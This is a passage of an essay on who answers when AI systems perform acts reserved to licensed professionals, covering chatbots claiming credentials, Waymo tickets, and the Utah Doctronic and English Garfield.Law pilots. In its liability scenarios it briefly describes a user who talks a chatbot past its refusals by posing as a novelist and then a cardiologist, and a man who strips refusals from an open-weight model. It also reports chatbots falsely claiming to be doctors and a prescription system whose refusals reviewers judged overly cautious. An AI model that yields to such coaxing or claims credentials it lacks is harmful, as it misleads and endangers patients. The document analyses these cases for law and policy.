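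Sparrow thinks a war can be just only if someone can answer for the killing, so he concludes that it would be unethical to send autonomous weapons into battle. Licensing codes similarly reserve acts partly to ensure that somebody accountable performs them. A company that persuaded a court that nobody could answer for its chatbot's diagnoses would have given the court a good reason to stop the company from offering them.

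### What a company can foresee

Nobody can foresee each answer a learning system will give, but the results across large numbers of answers are mostly foreseeable. Suppose a chatbot invents a credential in one conversation out of 10,000 and holds 50,000 conversations a day. The company can't predict which patients will hear the false claim, but it can expect about five a day and decide whether that is too many.

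Matthias considers this reply in a footnote and rejects it, because a statistic doesn't guarantee that a particular machine won't fail. But blame rarely requires knowledge of the particular case. We blame a drug company for hiding the rate of liver damage even though it doesn't know which patients will suffer it.

His examples also fit today's chatbots imperfectly. The elevators keep learning while they run, so earlier tests are a poor guide to their later behavior. Companies usually release a chatbot's underlying model in a fixed form, which they can test thousands of times first. But those tests can't cover everything users might type, whereas an elevator has only a few buttons.

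Matthias rejects having a human expert check the output. His example is a program that diagnoses lung cancer in rural areas without a pathologist, and he reasons that if an expert were available, nobody would need the machine. That no longer follows, because a lawyer can check a draft faster than she can write one, and licensing codes rely on her doing so. He is right about cases where no professional is involved, which are the ones that end up in dispute, such as that of Dela Torre, who turned to ChatGPT and dismissed her lawyers.

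### Responsibility for deploying the system

Several philosophers reply that people can be responsible for putting a system to work even if they don't control what it does next. Johannes Himmelreich argued in 2019 that a commander controls the harm an autonomous weapon causes because he decides whether to send it. Matthias concedes in another footnote that the elevator maker might be responsible for selling the system without proper warnings, but he calls this a different point. For reserved acts it is often the main point, because many statutes forbid offering or advertising the service, and companies do both on purpose.

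Sparrow likens autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who have enough autonomy that their commander doesn't control them, but not enough to deserve blame. This comparison helps his critics, because the law made it a crime to deploy child soldiers. In 2012 the International Criminal Court convicted Thomas Lubanga, a Congolese militia leader, of conscripting children under fifteen and using them to fight.

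But the court convicted Lubanga of using the children, not of what they did in battle, so part of Sparrow's point still holds. A company that carelessly launches a medical chatbot has done something wrong, but it is less guilty than a man who poses as a surgeon and operates.

Another proposal, from Champagne and Tonkens's *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, is that a person of high enough standing could volunteer to accept "blank check" responsibility for whatever a robot does. A doctor who agrees to answer for a clinic's chatbot does something similar. This works well for deciding who pays damages or loses a licence, but blame is harder to take on by agreement. We wouldn't think a man had committed a robbery because he offered to serve his brother's prison sentence for it.

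### Many people, each a little responsible

A chatbot is usually the work of many people. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci argued in 2021 that philosophers had conflated several gaps in responsibility. One concerns who deserves blame, two concern who must explain what happened, either to the people affected or to the public, and another concerns whether anyone feels obliged to prevent the next failure. They think machine learning is only one cause of these gaps, along with muddled organisations and laws. For example, if a hospital buys a program without deciding who will check it, better software wouldn't close the resulting gap.

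Maximilian Kiener went further in a 2025 article, arguing that AI produces an abundance of responsibility, with so many people at fault that it is difficult to deal with them all. The Hollis Road case is a plausible example, since the developer, the app company and the clinic could all have been careless.

Danaher, in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap*, draws the opposite conclusion from the same large number of contributors. If a hundred engineers each contributed a little, perhaps none of them deserves a punishment that matches a death. Both views can be right, because the total blame may be large even though each person's share is small. Suing the company solves this problem for compensation, since one defendant then pays for everyone's mistakes, but it doesn't help someone who wants to see a guilty person in prison.

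Daniel Tigard argues in a 2021 article that there is no responsibility gap, because we can hold people responsible by demanding an explanation and insisting on a change as well as by blaming them. Something like this happened in the Father Justin affair, when the group's president gave an explanation and the character got a new costume. Catholics who wanted an apology and a correction might reasonably have been satisfied, but an explanation helps a tenant who has lost her deposit much less.

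### Whether the gap is new

Matthias himself describes a case without a learning machine in which nobody is responsible for the harm. A technician on Earth is steering a rover on Mars during a sandstorm, with a 20-minute signal delay, when the rover falls into a hole. Society bears the cost, as it does with other accidents. In 2022, Peter Königs asked why AI should be different. He thinks that believers in responsibility gaps need to explain more clearly when gaps occur, and then why we should worry about them.

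The false cardiologist seems different from the rover mainly because the harm came through a lie, and we are used to holding a person responsible for a lie. But if the company really did everything a careful company would do, the patient has suffered an accident. He may still deserve compensation, but it is less obvious that he is owed someone to blame.

*No Such Thing as Killer Robots* raises a different objection, that the argument's picture of autonomous weapons is incoherent. If a machine makes genuine decisions, it ought to be responsible for them; otherwise, it is carrying out decisions that people made earlier. Sparrow would point to children, who make decisions before they are old enough to be blamed for them. That seems a good answer in principle, though it isn't clear that a chatbot that produces a licence number on request makes decisions in the way a child does.

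### The retribution gap

Danaher distinguishes compensation gaps from retribution gaps, which earlier writers had treated as one. A compensation gap exists when no one has to pay the victim. He thinks lawmakers can close it with strict liability, vicarious liability or public insurance. A retribution gap, which no insurance scheme can close, exists when people want to see a wrongdoer punished but nobody deserves punishment.

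Danaher's evidence is mostly psychological. People tend to see intention behind events, will punish rule-breakers even when doing so leaves them worse off, and care more about what an offender deserves than about deterring others. He concludes that as robots cause more harm, people will look for someone to punish. He thinks the robots won't deserve punishment because they lack the right kind of mind, and that their makers often won't either, because only intention, recklessness or gross negligence deserves retribution.

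Someone who believes in retribution might object that no gap exists if nobody deserves punishment, since nobody is escaping it. Danaher accepts this and says the danger comes from people's unsatisfied desire to punish, which may lead them to lose faith in the law or pick a scapegoat. He mentions the Japanese general Tomoyuki Yamashita, whom the Americans executed for his troops' crimes in the Philippines although he had allegedly lost contact with them.

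In a more recent case, a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Arizona in 2018. Prosecutors charged the safety driver but not Uber, and she pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received probation. She bore some blame, since investigators found that a television show had been streaming on her phone. But Uber had switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own software was driving. A doctor who has to approve 300 AI suggestions an hour could find herself in a similar position, because she is the person closest to the decision and has a licence that can be taken away.

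Danaher also warns that manufacturers could design robots to attract blame that belongs to the company. In one experiment he cites, people blamed a delivery robot more when it acted more independently. A chatbot that has a name and a face and claims a medical degree might draw anger in the same way.

For most reserved acts, though, the desire for retribution is probably weak. Few Catholics wanted anybody punished for Father Justin. The retribution gap becomes serious when somebody dies. The parents in the epilepsy case say their daughter died because of ChatGPT's advice, but they haven't struggled to find someone to hold responsible, and are suing OpenAI.

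### Three gaps in reserved acts

The table below puts six real cases through the five questions that any reserved act raises.

| Case | Did the act take effect? | Did it break a rule? | Who broke it? | State of mind | Who can enforce? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Father Justin's absolutions | No | Looks like simulation, but no offence without malice | Staff at most | Careless at most | Church authorities, against Catholics only |
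| PriestChat's "actual priests" | No | Probably | The founder | Presumably knew the promise was false | The FTC if the site made money; the Church if he is Catholic |
| ChatGPT's motion for Dela Torre | Yes, as a filing, but the judge refused it | Disputed | OpenAI, if anyone | Licensing claim needs no ill will | A court, if Nippon can sue |
| Emilie's licence number | Nothing to take effect | Probably | Character Technologies, according to the state | Not needed for an injunction | The state medical board |
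| ChatGPT's tapering schedule | No question of validity | Disputed | OpenAI, according to the parents | Carelessness could be enough for damages | The parents, for their loss |
| DoNotPay's "robot lawyer" | Nothing to take effect | Yes, according to the FTC | DoNotPay | Intent not needed | The FTC |

No row clearly shows a harm for which nobody deserves blame. Somebody wrote a false promise, skipped an obvious test or offered a service whose errors were well known. This is partly because the sample is biased towards fault, since blameless accidents rarely attract lawsuits or reporters. Still, the pattern suggests that people who talk about "the responsibility gap" often have one of three different problems in mind.

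A blame gap exists when nobody did anything wrong. Holding out, or claiming to be licensed, is the reserved act most likely to produce one, because even a well-tested chatbot can do it without any human telling it to. The example of a careful company whose chatbot falsely claims to be a cardiologist remains hypothetical. Each year it is also less plausible that such a company is blameless, because more people know that chatbots make things up.

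A sanction gap exists when somebody is at fault but the code can't punish them. Absolution is the clearest example. The makers of Father Justin were arguably careless, but canon law doesn't punish that kind of carelessness, and the present Code doesn't punish organisations.

A compensation gap exists when the victim has nobody to collect from. Legal advice is the best example, because bad advice usually causes only financial loss, which product liability generally doesn't cover. The gap can also be deliberate, as in the Mishnah's rule about fire in the hands of a child.

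The three don't have to occur together. A bankrupt impostor, for example, deserves blame and can pay nothing.

### A police stop with no driver

Driving is a reserved act because the law requires a licence for it. Newsday (2025) reports that in September 2025 police in San Bruno, California, stopped a driverless Waymo taxi after it made an illegal U-turn in front of them. They phoned Waymo to report a glitch but didn't write a ticket because, a sergeant explained, officers could ticket only a human driver or operator for a moving violation.

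Nearly all of this apparent responsibility gap was a matter of paperwork. Minor traffic offences generally don't depend on intent. Since 2012 California's vehicle code had defined the operator of a car with nobody in the driver's seat as whoever causes its autonomous technology to engage, which arguably meant Waymo. The company was already receiving parking tickets, which officers can leave on a car. Gazetteer SF's *Waymo has been slapped with more than 8,300 parking tickets* (2026) puts the fines since January 2025 at nearly $1 million. Many people who commented on the police department's post also blamed the company and were angry that officers hadn't ticketed it.

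A 2017 Texas law treated the owner of an automated driving system as the operator for traffic offences and the system itself as licensed to drive. The licensing rule is unusual because it lets a machine meet a requirement written for humans, while the owner still gets the tickets.

California's legislature first tried to send the manufacturer to traffic court. Jasperson (2024), writing for the state's Judicial Council, objected that traffic penalties suit individuals. If a driver ignores a ticket, a court can suspend her licence or take money from her wages, but a manufacturer has no driver's licence or wages. He asked for a process run by the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), and the council dropped its opposition once lawmakers removed the courts from the bill.

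As passed, the California Legislature's *Vehicle Code section 38752* allows an officer who sees a violation to issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance". The manufacturer must send it to the DMV within 72 hours and may contest it. The notice doesn't create a presumption that the car is unsafe. The scheme took effect on 1 July 2026, according to the California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026).

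The section sets no fine, so a human who makes the same U-turn is still treated more harshly. The real penalty is a restriction on the company's operations. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) lists the power to limit a company's fleet size, locations and speeds, and the weather in which its cars may drive. In November 2026 the department banned Waymo from the state's freeways as an "imminent hazard", as Kelety (2026) reported in *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* says the cars had been driving through construction zones. Waymo then stopped using freeways nationwide, according to Aguilar Prieto (2026) in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*.

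For software, restricting a permit makes more sense than ticketing each car. When one human driver misreads a construction zone, we learn little about the next driver, but a fleet that runs the same software is likely to repeat the mistake. Likewise, a chatbot that tells one patient it is a doctor is likely to tell others the same thing.

### An anonymous operator

Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so anyone can run those models privately. Suppose a man downloads such a model, modifies it so that it no longer refuses medical requests, and offers it through a messaging app as "Night Doctor". He uses a false name and charges nothing. A woman with diabetes follows its advice to halve her insulin and ends up in the hospital, at a cost of $30,000.

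The man is plainly to blame, so there is no blame gap. The woman's problem is that nobody can find him, as with a hit-and-run driver. Danaher notes a related difficulty when loose networks of people with no clear hierarchy build robots and AI, because it is hard to impose responsibility on an organisation that barely exists.

The developer is the obvious substitute, since it is known and may have money. If it knew the refusals could be removed in an afternoon, it could have expected somebody to remove them. But courts are often reluctant to hold one party liable for what another later did deliberately, and a developer that has published its weights can't recall the copies. The EU's new product liability directive also exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, though a company that releases weights to win customers for its paid services might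 not qualify.

The woman could still receive compensation even if nobody identified the man. In Britain, the Motor Insurers' Bureau, funded by motor insurers, pays people injured by untraced drivers. The EU directive expressly lets member states set up compensation schemes for victims who can't find anyone liable, but doesn't require them to.

### A foreign operator

Suppose a firm abroad sells Texans immigration applications for $50 each. A chatbot drafts them, and the firm advertises the chatbot as an attorney. The owner knows that no lawyer is involved. A client misses a deadline because of the chatbot's advice and loses $4,000.

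Fault is again easy to find. A Texas court could probably hear the case, because the firm deliberately sells to Texans. But courts have traditionally refused to collect another country's fines. They are more willing to enforce an award of damages, though few people would hire lawyers in two countries to recover $4,000.

Lawmakers can partly solve this by making someone closer to the victim liable for the product. When a manufacturer is outside the EU, the directive lets a victim claim from the importer or the manufacturer's representative in the EU. This works for physical goods such as toasters, which someone has to ship, but a person who opens a foreign website may not deal with an importer. Regulators can still ask payment companies and app stores to cut the firm off, which might stop the next sale but won't return the $4,000.

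Foreign call centres have sold bogus legal help for years, so none of this is unique to AI. The chatbot makes it cheaper because the firm no longer needs anyone who speaks the client's language.

### A user who coaxes the system

A man asks a chatbot how much of his late father's heart medicine he should take. It refuses and tells him to see a doctor. He says he is writing a novel, then says he is a cardiologist, and after an hour it tells him a dose. He takes it and collapses.

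He knew the system was meant to refuse and lied to get around it, so most of the blame is his. A jury in most American states could greatly reduce his damages, and the amended New York bill would exempt the chatbot's operator altogether. No code punishes him for seeking advice, and none needs to, because he hurt only himself.

If he sends the dose to his elderly neighbour and signs it "Dr. Patel", he is an impostor who used software to write his letter. Innocent agency easily covers him, and so does Ravina's rule about the courtyard.

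The difficult cases depend on how much the user had to coax the chatbot. Spotlight PA's reporter got a licence number from a Replika character just by telling the character it was a doctor. A company that blamed the user for that would be admitting how little it had done to prevent it. A user in the middle of a delusion may type much the same words as a prankster without knowingly tricking the chatbot, and the transcript alone may not show the difference.

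## What the answers imply for governing AI agents

The man who coaxed dosing advice from a chatbot still had to take the pills himself, and Dela Torre had to sign and file the motion ChatGPT drafted. An AI agent can file the motion, send the prescription, pay the fee and write to the other side in somebody's name without that human step.

### Acts that take effect before review

Suppose a woman owns a small cleaning company, and a supplier sues it for $18,000. Her AI agent has her passwords and files an answer through the court's website. She could have answered a suit against her personally, but American courts generally let a company appear only through a lawyer. The clerk accepts the filing, but two months later the supplier points out that no lawyer signed it. By then the deadline for a proper answer has passed. A lenient judge would give her time to hire a lawyer. A stricter one could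 strike the answer and award the supplier the $18,000.

A chatbot would have left her with a draft and time to show it to somebody. Asking for her approval wouldn't have helped much, because she didn't know the rule and would have clicked yes.

Software can also repeat an unlawful act quickly. *The legal dilemma of medical artificial intelligence in China* describes a Shanghai pharmacy chain that used AI to generate 350 fake prescriptions for human albumin, a blood product, in four days. The people behind the scheme were plainly to blame, but they could sell the drug long before an inspector read the first prescription.

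In *Governing AI Agents* (2025), the legal scholar Noam Kolt compares AI agents to human ones, such as brokers and company directors. Anyone who delegates work to an agent knows less than the agent does, must leave it some discretion, and may find that it has passed the work to somebody else. People usually handle these problems by rewarding good results, monitoring the agent and punishing disloyalty. Kolt argues that these methods work poorly on software that acts too fast for people to monitor and whose reasoning they can't interpret. He wants rules that make agents' actions visible and make somebody liable for them.

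He seems right about punishment but a little too pessimistic about monitoring, at least for reserved acts. A prescription has to go through a pharmacist, a court filing through a clerk and a payment through a bank, and each can refuse it. In that respect, an agent that acts is easier to govern than a chatbot that advises, because advice goes straight to the user.

Governments have begun to write guidance for AI agents in general. Singapore's voluntary framework of January 2026 advises companies to limit which tools and data an agent can reach, and to require human approval at important points, such as before an irreversible action. In February 2026 the American standards agency NIST began work on standards for agents, including how an agent should prove its identity and authority. Neither settles who may perform a reserved act. Lawmakers and regulators have five main options for settling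 that, which they can combine.

### Forbidding the act to AI

A legislature can make it illegal to let an AI system perform a reserved act, however well the system performs it. Illinois does this for therapy. New York's S7263, in its original form, would have done something similar for a long list of professions.

A ban is easy to state, and it doesn't depend on a busy professional noticing errors. Some specialists think prescribing needs one for now. *Artificial Intelligence Should Not Prescribe Alone*, a 2026 editorial, argues that the evidence may support supervised use of AI agents in selected tasks but doesn't justify letting them prescribe independently. Nobody has measured whether patients do better where a ban is in force. The main objection to a ban is that people who lose a legal service still need help and may turn to a worse one.

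Developers could also build the ban into the agent. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan, Janna Tay and Christoph Winter argue that the law should require agents to refuse to break a core set of laws, even when the user orders it. They think the law can place duties on an AI agent without making it a legal person. A duty to refuse fits the old rule that a thief can't excuse a theft by saying someone else ordered it. It would also have helped the cleaning company, because an agent that knew companies can't file without a lawyer would have stopped and told the owner.

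The proposal works best for rules as clear as that one. It works badly for a ban on practising law, because the agent would have to apply a definition on which the courts of New York and Texas have disagreed. A cautious developer would make the agent refuse anything doubtful. O'Keefe and his co-authors mostly have serious crimes and constitutional violations in mind, so this is more a reason not to extend their proposal to licensing law than an objection to it.

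### A licensed human who signs

Most professions already let a licensed person use software if she adopts the result as her own. The patient or client can then sue her, and the licensing board can revoke her licence.

Signing a document doesn't guarantee that the signer has checked it. Slaughter and May, a London law firm, describes *Cork v Smith* (2026), in which Pinsent Masons, another large firm, misled the High Court by relying on an AI system's search results and then reported itself to its regulator. An immigration tribunal also warned lawyers that year about false citations. The firms had a lot to lose, and a reader could catch this kind of error by looking up the case.

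The main objection is that the human becomes a token who takes the blame for work she couldn't really supervise. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. Some clinicians expect to be blamed this way. In interviews for *Healthcare Professionals’ Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan*, a consultant psychiatrist said he would probably be liable for following bad AI advice because he was the "clinician of record". The interviews covered only one country and are evidence of clinicians' fears rather than of court decisions.

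A regulator could test whether professionals check the AI output they sign. Airports project fake images of weapons onto the screens of staff who X-ray luggage, to see whether they notice. A medical board could require a clinic to plant some wrong prescriptions in each doctor's queue of AI suggestions. If a doctor who approves 300 suggestions an hour catches only two of ten planted errors, the clinic should slow the queue or stop counting her review as a safeguard.

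### Authorising the operator: Utah and Doctronic

Utah has gone furthest in letting software perform a reserved medical act. A state office for AI policy, created in 2024, can waive a rule for one company for up to a year at a time if the agency that enforces the rule agrees. In October 2025 the office and the state's licensing division signed a waiver agreement with Doctronic, a start-up whose AI system renews prescriptions that a doctor has already written.

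In the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), the licensing division promises not to act against Doctronic for unlawful practice over the renewals the agreement describes, as long as the company keeps to the terms. The agreement doesn't license the software. All other law stays in force, and an injured patient can still sue.

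A patient first proves his identity and photographs the pill bottle. The system looks for a newer prescription in a national database, then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent tests. It either sends the renewal to the pharmacy, marked as coming from AI, or passes the case to a doctor. It can't change a dose or renew a controlled substance, and the patient can ask for a human at any point.

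Doctronic's proposal had three phases. Doctors would check renewals for the first 250 patients before they went out, renewals for the next 1,000 patients afterwards, and then a monthly sample of 5 to 10 percent. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the state has since tightened the first phase by requiring doctors to check 250 prescriptions in each group of drugs. It also removed two of the original 192 drugs, including flecainide, which treats abnormal heart rhythms but can also cause them.

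Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports results from the pilot's first five months. The system recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91 percent of those recommendations. When the reviewer wanted more information, a second doctor looked at the case, and at least one of the two approved the renewal 97 percent of the time. Reviewers thought 31 percent of the system's refusals to renew were overly cautious.

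Suppose 1,000 patients ask for a renewal and the system approves 720. The first doctor questions about 65 of these approvals, and a second doctor agrees with about 22 of those objections. The 97 percent figure is also generous, because the second doctor rechecked only the renewals the first had questioned, which could only raise the score. Nobody rechecked the other 655 or so. The reviewers worked with Doctronic, although the state has begun an independent review.

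Doctronic's own analyses rated the risk to patients from its early disagreements with doctors as minor to moderate at worst. After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* recorded no serious safety incidents, some weaknesses that outside testers had found by attacking the system, and no robust evidence yet of any benefit. State of Utah slides for the medical board add that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as with each other. That is reassuring, but it applies only to supervised renewals. Seven months in, Doctronic was still in its first phase, so the pilot hadn't yet tested whether the system is safe when nobody checks its decisions first.

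The state's medical board learned of the agreement only after it was made. In April 2026, 11 of its 14 members signed a letter that complained about this and asked the state to suspend the pilot (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) defended the pilot the next day, and the two sides later set up a working group. The American College of Physicians objected that a refill request is sometimes a doctor's chance to notice that a patient is getting worse. Doctronic's questions are meant to catch that, but they work only if the patient describes the change.

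### Whose name is on the prescription

Utah's AI system issues every renewal under the name of a licensed doctor. The state's AI office says this puts "an accountable practitioner" behind each one. But if the system reaches its third phase and renews 10,000 prescriptions a month, at least 9,000 will carry the name of a doctor who never saw them.

The Doctronic agreement also protects that doctor. The licensing division promises not to enforce its rules on unprofessional conduct against a doctor who is only the named prescriber and has no contact with the patient. This is fair to her, since she didn't make the decision. But the state can't discipline her for such a renewal while the agreement lasts, so her name on the prescription mostly serves to identify whom the patient can sue. The office's statement that licensing standards for these doctors are "untouched" is hard to reconcile with that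 promise.

The AI office says that companies must self-insure or carry malpractice insurance that covers AI, and may not broadly disclaim liability for medical harm in their terms. Malpractice insurance offers protection, but self-insurance depends on the company's own funds, and start-ups often run out of money.

Doctronic's first term ended in October 2026, and Utah doesn't appear to have announced an extension, but the state is still approving pilots. Vaidya (2026), in *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health*, reports three new ones that could eventually provide care plans and medication without human review. Nolla Health's system may write first-time prescriptions for acne, from $4.99 a month according to Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*. Two doctors must approve each prescription at first, and the company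 can move to later checks only if doctors agree with the system at least 95 percent of the time and it misses none of its mandatory stops. The system can prescribe only creams and similar treatments, and it turns away anyone under 18, the age group in which acne is most common.

Federal law technically doesn't allow AI to handle prescriptions either, and Utah can't waive it, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). The Food and Drug Administration has signalled that it won't intervene, but a later administration could reverse that position.

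### Authorising the operator: Garfield.Law

England has authorised an AI business without suspending any rule. In spring 2025 the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA), which regulates solicitors in England and Wales, approved Garfield.Law, a firm that uses a language model to recover debts of up to £10,000. The firm holds the licence, and the SRA's *Register of licensed bodies (ABS)* lists conducting litigation among the reserved activities it may carry on. The register also names the firm's co-founder, the solicitor Philip Young, as head of both legal practice and finance.

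Under the SRA's conditions, the system can't propose case law, which language models are prone to invent, and it takes a step only when the client approves. Named solicitors are accountable for everything it produces. Like any English law firm, Garfield must carry insurance, and a firm of its type needs cover of at least £3 million per claim. Young told the Law Society Gazette that approval took eight months. According to Legal Futures' *SRA authorises first AI-only law firm*, he checked live claims himself at first and planned to move to sampling once he was confident.

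If Garfield makes a bad mistake, the SRA can discipline Young or take away the firm's licence. Utah has promised not to use its equivalent powers over a mistake that Doctronic makes within the agreed terms. The English approach is the better model where an entity can hold a licence, because it leaves the sanction in place. Most American states license individual lawyers and forbid non-lawyers to own law firms, so they would have to change those rules before adopting it.

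The evidence on Garfield's work is thin. The Law Society of Ireland's *First litigation win for AI law firm* (2026) reports that a freelancer used Garfield to prepare and bring a claim for unpaid fees, and won £7,000 at Wandsworth County Court in June 2026. One judgment is almost no evidence of how often the system makes mistakes. The client's approval is also a weaker safeguard than it sounds, as the example of the cleaning company's owner shows. A freelancer can tell whether a letter states the right debt but probably not whether it pleads the right cause of action.

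In February 2026 the SRA authorised a second AI firm, LawFairy, which analyses visa eligibility and routes to citizenship. Thomas (2026), in *Future of law*, says no other country has taken this approach. Immigration is a much harder test than debt collection, because a family that relies on wrong visa advice may have to leave the country, while a freelancer whose claim fails loses some money.

The general objection to authorisation is that regulators must judge a product that keeps changing, often using figures from the company that makes it. Utah says independent auditors will check the figures, which is the right response if the state pays for enough auditing.

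### Making the agent say what it is

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since August 2026, requires providers to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that users know they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover. The duty doesn't require the system to say whom it acts for. If an agent phones a tenant about her rent, she may learn that it is AI and still not know whether it speaks for her landlord, a debt buyer or a fraudster.

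To answer that question, Alan Chan and colleagues suggested in 2024 that each running copy of an AI system carry an ID that would let anyone dealing with it look up who is responsible for it and whether it has passed any safety checks. Tobin South and colleagues proposed in 2025 that agents carry a digital credential from the person who sent them, showing what the agents may do. A court's website could then detect that the cleaning company's agent came from the owner and that she wasn't a lawyer.

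These systems are proposals, but the Doctronic agreement already contains a simple version. Before discussing a renewal, the company must give its name, disclose that it uses AI, explain how it will use the patient's data and say where to complain. The patient must acknowledge this. The pharmacist is also told that the renewal came from AI, which matters more because the pharmacist is the one who can stop it. *Governing AI for Mental Health* describes Utah's law on mental health chatbots, which also relies on disclosure and sets fines of up to $2,500 per violation.

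Disclosure is easy to implement, and it directly addresses false claims to be human or licensed. Companies have a motive to hide it because it cut sales so much in the Chinese phone experiment. The main weakness of disclosure is that an honest agent can still be wrong. The tenant who got a wrong court date from a chatbot labelled "AI" still lost her deposit. An ID helps only if somebody has verified it, since a fraudster can type in any name.

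### Making sure someone can pay

A state can require anyone who runs an AI agent for reserved work to register and to carry insurance or post a bond, which is a third party's guarantee to pay injured customers up to a set sum. California already requires legal document assistants, who type up court forms for people without lawyers, to register with a county and post a $25,000 bond, and they may not give legal advice. It also requires companies that put driverless cars on its roads to show that they could pay $5 million in damages.

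This is the only one of the five options that is mainly about compensation. It would have helped the woman whom Night Doctor advised to halve her insulin, if its operator had complied. But bonds sized for human assistants are too small for software. A human who gives a client the wrong court date has probably made one mistake, while a chatbot may repeat the error to 1,000 tenants. If each tenant loses $2,000, the total loss is $2 million, and a $25,000 bond would fully compensate only twelve of them.

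Insurers also worry about that kind of loss. In late 2025 several American insurers, including Great American and WR Berkley, asked regulators to let them exclude AI claims from ordinary business policies. If cover stays hard to buy, a duty to insure would in effect be a ban for firms that can't insure themselves.

Insurance also pays only when somebody is liable, so if a careful company owes the patient nothing, neither does its insurer. The original S7263 had the opposite defect, making operators liable without ensuring that they could pay. A legislature that wants the tenant to get her deposit back needs both a liability rule and insurance to cover it.

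### What the rules cost

The best argument against strict rules is that many people now get no professional help. The Legal Services Corporation, which funds legal aid in the United States, estimated in 2022 that low-income Americans got no help, or not enough, with 92 percent of their substantial civil legal problems. According to Doctronic's proposal, 24 of Utah's 29 counties are short of primary care doctors in at least some areas. Medical Economics (2026) reports that new patients in large American cities wait about 26 days on average to see a doctor, and that Doctronic charges $4 for a prescription renewal. A video visit with one of Doctronic's own doctors costs $39. Garfield's letters start at £2, according to the Law Society Gazette, and the SRA's chief executive defended Garfield's approval by pointing to the small businesses that struggle to get legal help.

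For people who would otherwise have no doctor or lawyer, the fair comparison is between using AI and going without. An AI system that renews prescriptions may make a few more mistakes than a careful physician and still do good if a man with high blood pressure would otherwise run out of pills.

But the authorised services don't reach the people who need them most. Doctronic renews only prescriptions that a doctor has already written, so it doesn't help people who have never managed to see one. Garfield helps creditors. Young argues that it is good for defendants too, but a service that lets a freelancer sue a hospitality business cheaply also lets a landlord sue a tenant cheaply. Cheaper lawsuits would be a mixed blessing for people who can't afford to defend themselves. The volunteers in *Upsolve* wanted to help those defendants, but New York's licensing law prohibited it.

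Strict rules also protect incumbents, and the doctors who wanted the Utah pilot suspended are in a profession that earns money from refill visits. That financial interest doesn't make them wrong about declining patients. But authorisation also creates incumbents. An agreement in Utah covers only one named company, and a tenants' charity is unlikely to spend eight months answering a regulator's questions. A published standard that any firm could meet would be fairer than a series of private agreements.

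The third drawback is that honest firms bear most of the burden. Night Doctor's operator wouldn't register, insure or disclose anything, and anyone can run an open-weight model at home whatever the law says. The difference between acting and advising matters here too. Night Doctor can tell a woman to halve her insulin, but it can't get a prescription past a pharmacist who checks the prescriber's number. That check fails when the pharmacy is part of the fraud, as in the Shanghai case. Nobody checks bad advice before the patient receives it, so the best defence may be the next professional the patient sees. Etkin and Joralemon (2026), in *Who bears liability when AI gives bad prescribing advice*, argue that doctors may come to have a duty to ask patients what an AI has told them to take. They mention a test in which ChatGPT said that Paxlovid, a Covid drug, was safe to take with the heart drug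 verapamil, although the two interact dangerously.

### Which option suits which act

A doctor can write a prescription by reading and signing a draft produced by software, but a priest cannot absolve anyone by reading and signing a chatbot's absolution, because the sacrament requires him to perform the act himself. For acts like absolution, a human signature is useless. Authorisation and insurance don't help either, since a regulator cannot give software the power to absolve and a payout cannot replace the sacrament. Banning software from performing such acts adds little, because its attempts have no effect anyway.

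An AI's absolution harms the penitent who believes it worked. Disclosure is therefore the most useful secular rule for religious acts, along with ordinary fraud law for sites like PriestChat. Churches can add rules for their own members, such as a diocesan penalty for launching an untested chatbot priest. The same reasoning applies to a quorum or a rabbi's ruling, at least in communities that require a human.

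Other acts require a human only because a legislature decided so. A state could let an AI agent administer oaths, as it lets electronic agents make contracts, and the oaths would then be valid. States should be slow to let AI agents perform acts whose purpose is to obtain a human's judgment. Vatican City's rule that a judge must weigh the evidence himself would also suit secular courts, because litigants should have their cases decided by someone who can be questioned and removed.

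For licensed services, authorising the operator looks like the best of the five where the task is narrow, a professional can measure the errors, and someone can undo them. Examples are renewing a stable patient's blood pressure pills and writing a letter about an unpaid invoice. The operator should have insurance from an outside insurer, be liable for harm without proof of carelessness, and hold a licence that the regulator can revoke. Requiring a named human is worthwhile only while she has time to read what goes out in her name.

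Tapering an epilepsy drug fails that test because the harm is grave and can't be reversed, so for now a doctor should keep doing it, using the software as she likes. Therapy is disputed. If Illinois is right that a human must conduct the conversation, good trial results wouldn't justify handing it to software. If therapy is a treatment like any other, results like Therabot's should count, and a supervised pilot would be more sensible than a ban.

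A safeguard much simpler than any of these would have been enough for the cleaning company's owner. If the court's website had required a lawyer's bar number before accepting an answer from a company, it would have stopped her agent on the first day, when she still had weeks to find a lawyer.
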